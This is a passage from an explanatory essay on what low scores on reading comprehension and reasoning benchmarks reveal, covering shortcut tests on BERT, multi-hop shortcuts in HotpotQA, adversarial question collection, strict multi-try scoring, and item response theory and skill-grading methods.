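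*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* describes a more direct test from 2020. For each of 12 skills, the researchers removed the information that skill uses and gave BERT the altered text. If BERT still answered correctly, the question did not require the skill. The table shows the change in BERT's score, as a percentage of its original score, for seven of the skills.

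| What the researchers did to the passage | Skill | SQuAD | RACE | Average of 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled the words in each sentence | Grammar | −32.1% | −13.3% | −21.5% |
| Dropped words such as "the" and "of" | Function words | −11.8% | −9.8% | −10.8% |
| Shuffled the sentences | Links between sentences | −1.3% | −2.9% | −4.6% |
| Replaced numbers with random ones | Arithmetic | −2.2% | −1.5% | −2.8% |
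| Dropped words such as "not" and "if" | Logic | −0.5% | −1.5% | −1.3% |
| Dropped pronouns | Working out what "she" refers to | −0.2% | −0.7% | −0.9% |
| Dropped words such as "because" | Stated causes | −0.3% | −0.8% | −0.4% |

Shuffling affects almost every question, so the first rows are strong evidence that BERT could often answer correctly without normal sentences. Even the 21.5% drop overstates how much it needs grammar, because its training had included no scrambled text. When the researchers trained it on scrambled sentences too, the average drop was only 8.2%.

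The rows for arithmetic, logic and causes are much weaker evidence, because they average over all questions. If 3% of a dataset's questions are numeric, a model could get them all wrong and its overall score would fall by only about 3%. The small drops show that few questions in these datasets depend on numbers or on "not", but they don't show that a model can answer a numeric question without its numbers. Finding that out would require running the same test on numeric questions alone.

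BERT evidently did not answer questions the way a person would. The researchers took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly and shuffled all the words of each passage. People found only 30% of the questions still solvable, while BERT answered 75% correctly. One passage describes a teacher who begins class by praising each student in turn. Once shuffled, it is unreadable, but BERT still chose "He praises his students one by one", perhaps because of some pattern in the options.

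How much a text's structure matters also depends on the dataset. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) shuffled the sentences of each passage. BERT's F1 fell from 75.6% to 70.5% on a later version of SQuAD, and from 58.7% to 38.7% on TriviaQA, where the documents are about six times as long.

These removal tests can show that a question doesn't need a skill only if the model answers it correctly, so they can't show this for the wrong answers that make a score low. Shortcuts affect how we interpret a low score mainly by raising the scores on other types that we compare it with. Suppose the model from the opening example has the skills to answer 60% of factoid questions and 60% of numeric ones. If shortcuts solve three-quarters of the remaining factoid questions and none of the remaining numeric ones, it will score 90% and 60%. The 30-point difference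 would then come entirely from the factoid questions being easier to answer without understanding.

### One hop instead of two

Multi-hop questions are meant to require combining facts from different places, but some can be answered without doing so. The HotpotQA dataset has 113,000 multi-hop questions, each with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, of which two contain the necessary facts and eight are distractors. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that bonobos used to be called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without first learning which animal the reserve protects.

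Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine information from two. It reached an F1 of 67%, within 3 points of the best systems of the time. People often didn't need the second paragraph either. On 200 "bridge" questions, where one fact leads to the next as in the bonobo example, people given all ten paragraphs had an F1 of 87.4%. A different group, given every paragraph except one of the two meant to be necessary, had 82.1%.

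The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

- 27 needed both facts.
- 35 needed only one because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo example.
- 26 contained redundant information. One asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded a certain company, but the company had only one founder.
- 8 had never required more than one fact.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

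Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence without seeing the others. It still picked a sentence containing the answer for 57% of questions in HotpotQA and 66% in WikiHop, another multi-hop dataset, compared with about 6% for picking at random. Finding the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these figures probably overstate somewhat how many questions the model could answer. On WikiHop, though, a model that saw only the question and the answer options chose correctly 59.7% of the time.

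HotpotQA also contains comparison questions, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. On those that clearly required two facts, the one-paragraph BERT had an F1 of 54%, about what it would get by choosing between the two names at random. The low score here does show that the model lacks an ability, which its higher score on other questions hides. Researchers could be sure of this because they had built the model so that it could not combine paragraphs. With an ordinary model, they would have seen only the lower score on comparison questions and might have blamed a difficulty with dates.

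The shortcuts are harder to remove than to find. Min and colleagues replaced the distractors with paragraphs that their model was likely to choose by mistake, which cut its F1 from 67% to 47%. After training on similar paragraphs, the model recovered to 60%, although it still couldn't combine information from two paragraphs.

### Questions chosen to fool a model

A low score may also reflect the way researchers collected the questions. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) repeated SQuAD's procedure, in which a worker writes a question and highlights the answer in the passage, but let the worker keep the question only if a model got it wrong. They did this separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, then labelled 100 questions from each collection, assigning each question up to three of 13 comprehension types.

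The model that workers were trying to beat affected the mix of question types. The passage states the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. Comparisons made up 11% of the questions written against BiDAF, but only 1% of those written against BERT and 3% of those written against RoBERTa. BiDAF was probably worse at comparisons, so workers used them more often against it. The share of a type in an adversarial dataset can therefore depend on the weaknesses of a model that is no longer in use.

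Some of the difficulty was specific to the individual trained copy rather than to the kind of model. The researchers retrained each opponent on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original copy scores zero by design, because workers kept only the questions it got wrong. The table shows exact match on the development questions.

| Opponent | People | Retrained copies | Gap to original copy | Gap to retrained copies |
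|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 63.0% | 10.7% | 63 points | 52 points |
| BERT | 59.2% | 19.7% | 59 points | 40 points |
| RoBERTa | 58.1% | 15.7% | 58 points | 42 points |

For BERT, retraining alone removed a third of the gap. Workers had found some real weaknesses in BERT, but also some flaws specific to one training run. The 2022 experiment avoided most of this problem by excluding from its scores the model that the writers had tried to fool.

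Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, to write questions meant to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or to write questions without a model to fool. All three groups saw the same Wikipedia passages. More of the questions meant to fool a model required numerical reasoning, and differences in the passages or the workers can't easily explain this.

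This seems to conflict with the earlier study, where numbers were less often the answers to adversarial questions than to SQuAD questions. But a question with a numeric answer is easy for a model that only has to find a number in the passage, and hard if the model first has to compare several. Every answer in both studies had to be a span of the passage, so "numerical reasoning" here excludes questions whose answer is a calculated number that doesn't appear in the passage.

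Kaushik and colleagues also report scores that separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. For passages where at least one question had fooled BERT, its exact match was 32.5% on ordinary questions, 29.6% on a random selection of adversarial questions, and, by design, zero on the questions that had fooled it. Trying to write difficult questions therefore lowered BERT's score by only about 3 points, and almost all the rest of the drop came from keeping only the questions that succeeded. For this reason, an adversarial score does not estimate how well a model handles a question type in general.

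### Why models miss easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* is also a collection of questions that models had missed, but most of the models tested on it came out after the questions were written. Kelly and colleagues wrote prompts that people should find easy and kept those that at least one model in a panel got wrong at least once. The final test has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original prompt and three variants with the same logic but different names, wording or images.

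Each model answered every prompt six times. The strictest score estimates how often a model would be right on four tries at each of the four prompts, 16 answers in all. If *c* of the six answers to a prompt are correct, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. A single mistake is costly. A model that is right five times out of six on one prompt, and always right on the other three, has a single-try accuracy of 96% on the family. Its strict score is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

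The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 98% and 92%. The lower figures don't show that people are better, because nobody tested people on the variants. Individual people answered 91% of the original prompts correctly. At that rate, someone whose mistakes were independent would get all four prompts in a family right only 68% of the time, even with one try at each.

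A model that lacked the skill a family requires should tend to fail the whole family, but models mostly didn't. Among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on just one of the four prompts. The strict scores were only 2 to 8 points higher than they would have been if failures on the four prompts had been unrelated. Chance doesn't fully explain the mistakes, though, because about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and different models often failed the same prompt. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with hardly any mistakes on the other three prompts. Something about that variant made it hard, but the label "spatial reasoning" doesn't identify what.

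The researchers had a language model, Claude Fable 5.2, judge the cause of each kind of failure. It attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, such as misjudging a direction in a picture or miscounting objects that partly hide each other. A second model agreed on the cause in 84% of cases, but people only spot-checked the labels. More than half of the prompts include an image, so the 73% figure does not apply to reading tests. However, reading tests share the general problem that a category's name can suggest the wrong cause of failure. For example, "object counting" suggests a numeric error even when the model's only mistake is overlooking a mug in the picture.

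Varying how long a model reasons is a better way to look for the cause of a low score. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on mathematical and symbolic tasks was 55% at low effort and 98% at high effort, so it failed at low effort mostly because it didn't work through the steps. On visual tasks, the extra effort raised the score only from 67% to 70%.

People and models also did badly on different types of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects and reading text in images, where the models were weak. The two sets of scores come from different selections of prompts, so only the order of the categories is comparable. A reviewer attributed nearly all of the people's errors to slips rather than to faulty prompts. Few would conclude from such slips that people can't reason logically, and the same caution should apply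 to a model's occasional slips.

A model can also reason correctly and then give the wrong answer. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, had people check 2,598 responses that three open models gave to multi-hop questions. The models had all the necessary evidence and wrote out their steps. One question was which film has the director who was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that Norman Jewison (born 1926) directed *Moonstruck*, that Nicole Holofcener (born 1960) directed *Please Give*, and that Jewison was born first, but then answered "Please Give".

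In 145 responses, every step was sound but the reasoning as a whole failed. In 69 of these, the model established the right answer but submitted another, as with the two films. In 51 it pursued something the question didn't ask for, and in 25 it stopped too early. This pattern accounts for 132 of the 484 wrong answers, or 27%. In another 199 wrong answers, the reasoning addressed the question and led to the answer, so the fault was presumably a step that the evidence did not support. The remaining 153 had both kinds of fault.

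A test that scored only the answers would count the film question as a failure to reason about time, although the model put the two births in the right order in its written steps. Those steps may not be what produced the answer, so they do not prove that the model reasoned this way, but they make it unlikely that the model failed because it could not compare two dates. The three models are also fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may make this mistake less often.

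Finally, a correct answer may be marked wrong. Pugaliya, Route and colleagues (2019), in *Bend but Don't Break?*, examined 100 answers scored as completely wrong for each combination of four models and four datasets. In some cases, more than 10% of them were factually correct. One model answered that car loans typically last "5 years", but the reference answer was "60-month". Such marking errors affect some question types more than others, because durations and quantities can be written in more ways than a person's name.

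### Inferring abilities from the answers

Researchers can also do without types and infer what a question demands from who gets it right. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, gives each reader an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the reader has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73% when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2, so questions with a high *a* separate strong readers from weak ones more sharply. A computer estimates ability, difficulty and *a* together from a table of right and wrong answers.

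Kelly and colleagues used this method to choose which fifth of their test to publish. They fitted the formula to 84,864 answers, grouped the original prompts by category and difficulty, and picked those with the highest discrimination. The models ranked almost exactly the same on the published part as on the full test, with a correlation of 0.97.

With only one ability per reader, however, the formula implies that the reader with the higher ability is more likely to be right on every question (as long as *a* is positive). That can't be true of people and models if one group is better at deduction and the other at counting objects. A version with several abilities per reader avoids this problem. It gives each question a difficulty and a separate weight for each ability.

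Gor, Daumé and colleagues introduced a method that works this way, CAIMIRA, in *Do Great Minds Think Alike?* (2024). It uses the text of each question to estimate its weights, and no annotator has to group the questions in advance. They applied it to answers that 155 people and about 70 question-answering systems gave to thousands of quiz questions. People did better on questions that required working out an answer from indirect clues, and the best language models did better when the question clearly specified a fact to retrieve.

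The method doesn't name the abilities it finds. Researchers have to look at the questions with a high weight on an ability and decide what they have in common, which brings back the annotator's judgement at a later stage. The abilities also depend on who took the test. If every reader in the table is good at arithmetic, the method can't detect that some questions need it. It may also merge two skills that nearly always occur in the same questions. CAIMIRA's results come from quiz questions, which test knowledge without a passage, so they don't show which abilities would emerge from a reading test.

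### Grading demands instead of naming types

Another approach keeps human descriptions of skills but replaces the yes/no label with a grade. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents rubrics for 18 scales, known as ADeLe, that cover kinds of reasoning, kinds of knowledge and other demands. A language model uses the rubrics to grade each question, with 0 meaning no demand of that kind. The ferry question might get a low grade for quantitative reasoning and 0 for specialist knowledge, while a physics exam problem would get high grades for both.

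Like Rogers and colleagues' separate dimensions, grades remove the need to choose between overlapping types. They also allow a better test of whether a particular skill explains a low score. If a model's accuracy falls steadily as the quantitative grade rises and the other grades stay low, arithmetic is a more plausible explanation than it would be if we had only the model's average score on numeric questions. The researchers measured each model's ability on a scale as the level at which it had an even chance of success. They found that many benchmarks also measure things their makers didn't intend, and that, for 15 models, the grades predicted success on new questions better than the alternatives they tried.

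Grading still assumes that a reader needs the skill to answer the question. A grade reflects what a question seems to require, so the bonobo question could get a high grade for combining facts even though a reader can answer it from one paragraph. The grades also depend on the language model that assigns them. A drop in accuracy at high grades still doesn't show which step failed. To identify the failed step in the ferry question, a researcher could give the model being tested the two times and ask only for the difference, then give it the whole passage and ask only for the two times.
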